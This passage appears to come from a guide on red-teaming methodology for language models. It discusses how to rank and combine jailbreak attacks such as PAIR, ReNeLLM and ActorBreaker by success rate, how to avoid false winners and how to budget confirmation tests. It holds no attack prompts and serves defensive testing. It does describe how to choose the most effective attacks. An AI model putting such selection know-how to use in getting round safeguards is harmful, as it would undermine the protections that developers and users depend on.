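
Developers replace their models often, so a careful ranking can be out of date by the time it is finished. The International Network advises testers to record the model version, the company serving it and the settings, because models served under the same name by different providers can differ in capability. If the version changes between screening and confirmation, a fall in the leader's score could come from the new version instead of luck. The team can check by re-running the attack on the old version.

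Extra precision on one target also has limited value if the attack will be used on others. In the scores that Nguyen and colleagues published, an attack that led on one model kept on average a little over a third of its lead on another. If that holds elsewhere, a 5-point lead on today's model predicts a lead of about 2 points on the next one. A team that will use the attack on future models should therefore divide its confirmation tests among several targets, even if it can't rank the attacks precisely on any of them. A company comparing attacks on one product that it is about to release should run all its tests on that product.

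### A set of attacks instead of one winner

When the goal is to find weaknesses, the attack with the highest ASR may not be the most useful one to add to a set. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests. B succeeds on 55, of which 50 are among A's 60. C succeeds on only 25, but A failed on 20 of those. A and B cover 65 requests between them, while A and C cover 80. A ranking by ASR would put C last, even though it adds more to A than B does.

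A simple way to build such a set is to start with the attack that covers the most requests, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most remaining requests. The resulting set may not be the best possible, but it covers at least 63% as many requests as the best set of the same size. The team can give extra weight to the most serious harms. It should also look at each type of request separately, since an attack that succeeds on 90% of requests about one danger and on no others might score only 9% overall and miss any shortlist based on the average.

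The winner's curse also affects sets of attacks. Ten attacks can form 120 sets of three, and the set with the highest coverage in screening will probably have lower coverage on new requests. It therefore needs a confirmation test, just as a single attack does. As with PAIR's three templates, the team should also compare the set with three runs of its best member.

Keeping a set of attacks protects against changes of target better than keeping only the winner. In *SoK*, LLM-Adaptive scored zero on three models but led or tied for the lead on six others, so a team that had screened its attacks on one of those three would have discarded it. Keeping both ReNeLLM and ActorBreaker would have required more tests but avoided wrongly clearing the model where ReNeLLM failed.

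Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming is meant to prove that a failure is possible and to find problems nobody had thought of, not to produce measurements. A varied set of attacks is more useful for that purpose than the top-ranked one. A single attack, used the same way each time, is more convenient for tracking whether a developer's models are getting safer, so a team may reasonably keep one attack for tracking and a varied set for everything else.

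### Missed attacks and false winners

Choosing a false winner from a good shortlist usually does little harm. If the team picks the attack with a true rate of 55% instead of the one with 60%, it underestimates the danger by 5 points. Dropping a strong, unusual attack during screening can do much more harm, because the team may then release a model without knowing about a weakness that attackers will find. The AI Security Institute makes it a priority not to underestimate dangerous capabilities, for a similar reason.

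The comparison of costs gives a rule for how long the shortlist should be. If q is the chance that an attack would turn out to matter, re-testing it is worthwhile when

q × (cost of missing it) > (cost of re-testing it)

Suppose that missing the best attack is 100 times as bad as running one extra re-test. The team should then re-test any attack with more than a 1% chance of being better than the leader. With 100 screening requests, an attack that scores 15 points behind the leader has about a 1.7% chance of being better, if every true rate was equally likely beforehand. At 17 points, Gupta's margin for ten attacks, the chance is 0.8%. This team would therefore re-test attacks within about 16 points of the leader, so Gupta's rule would suit it well and a fixed shortlist of three might be too short. In practice the team has to guess the ratio of 100, but it can at least see how large the ratio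 must be to justify another re-test.

A false winner does more harm in other settings. When researchers claim that a new attack is the best, a lucky score misleads everyone who relies on the claim, and they should guard against this with a larger confirmation test rather than a longer shortlist. A false winner is also the worse error when ranking defenses, because a company that installs one trusts a defense that doesn't work, while a company that overlooks a good defense misses some protection. The confirmation test for defenses therefore needs both fresh requests and attackers who know the defense and are trying to beat it.
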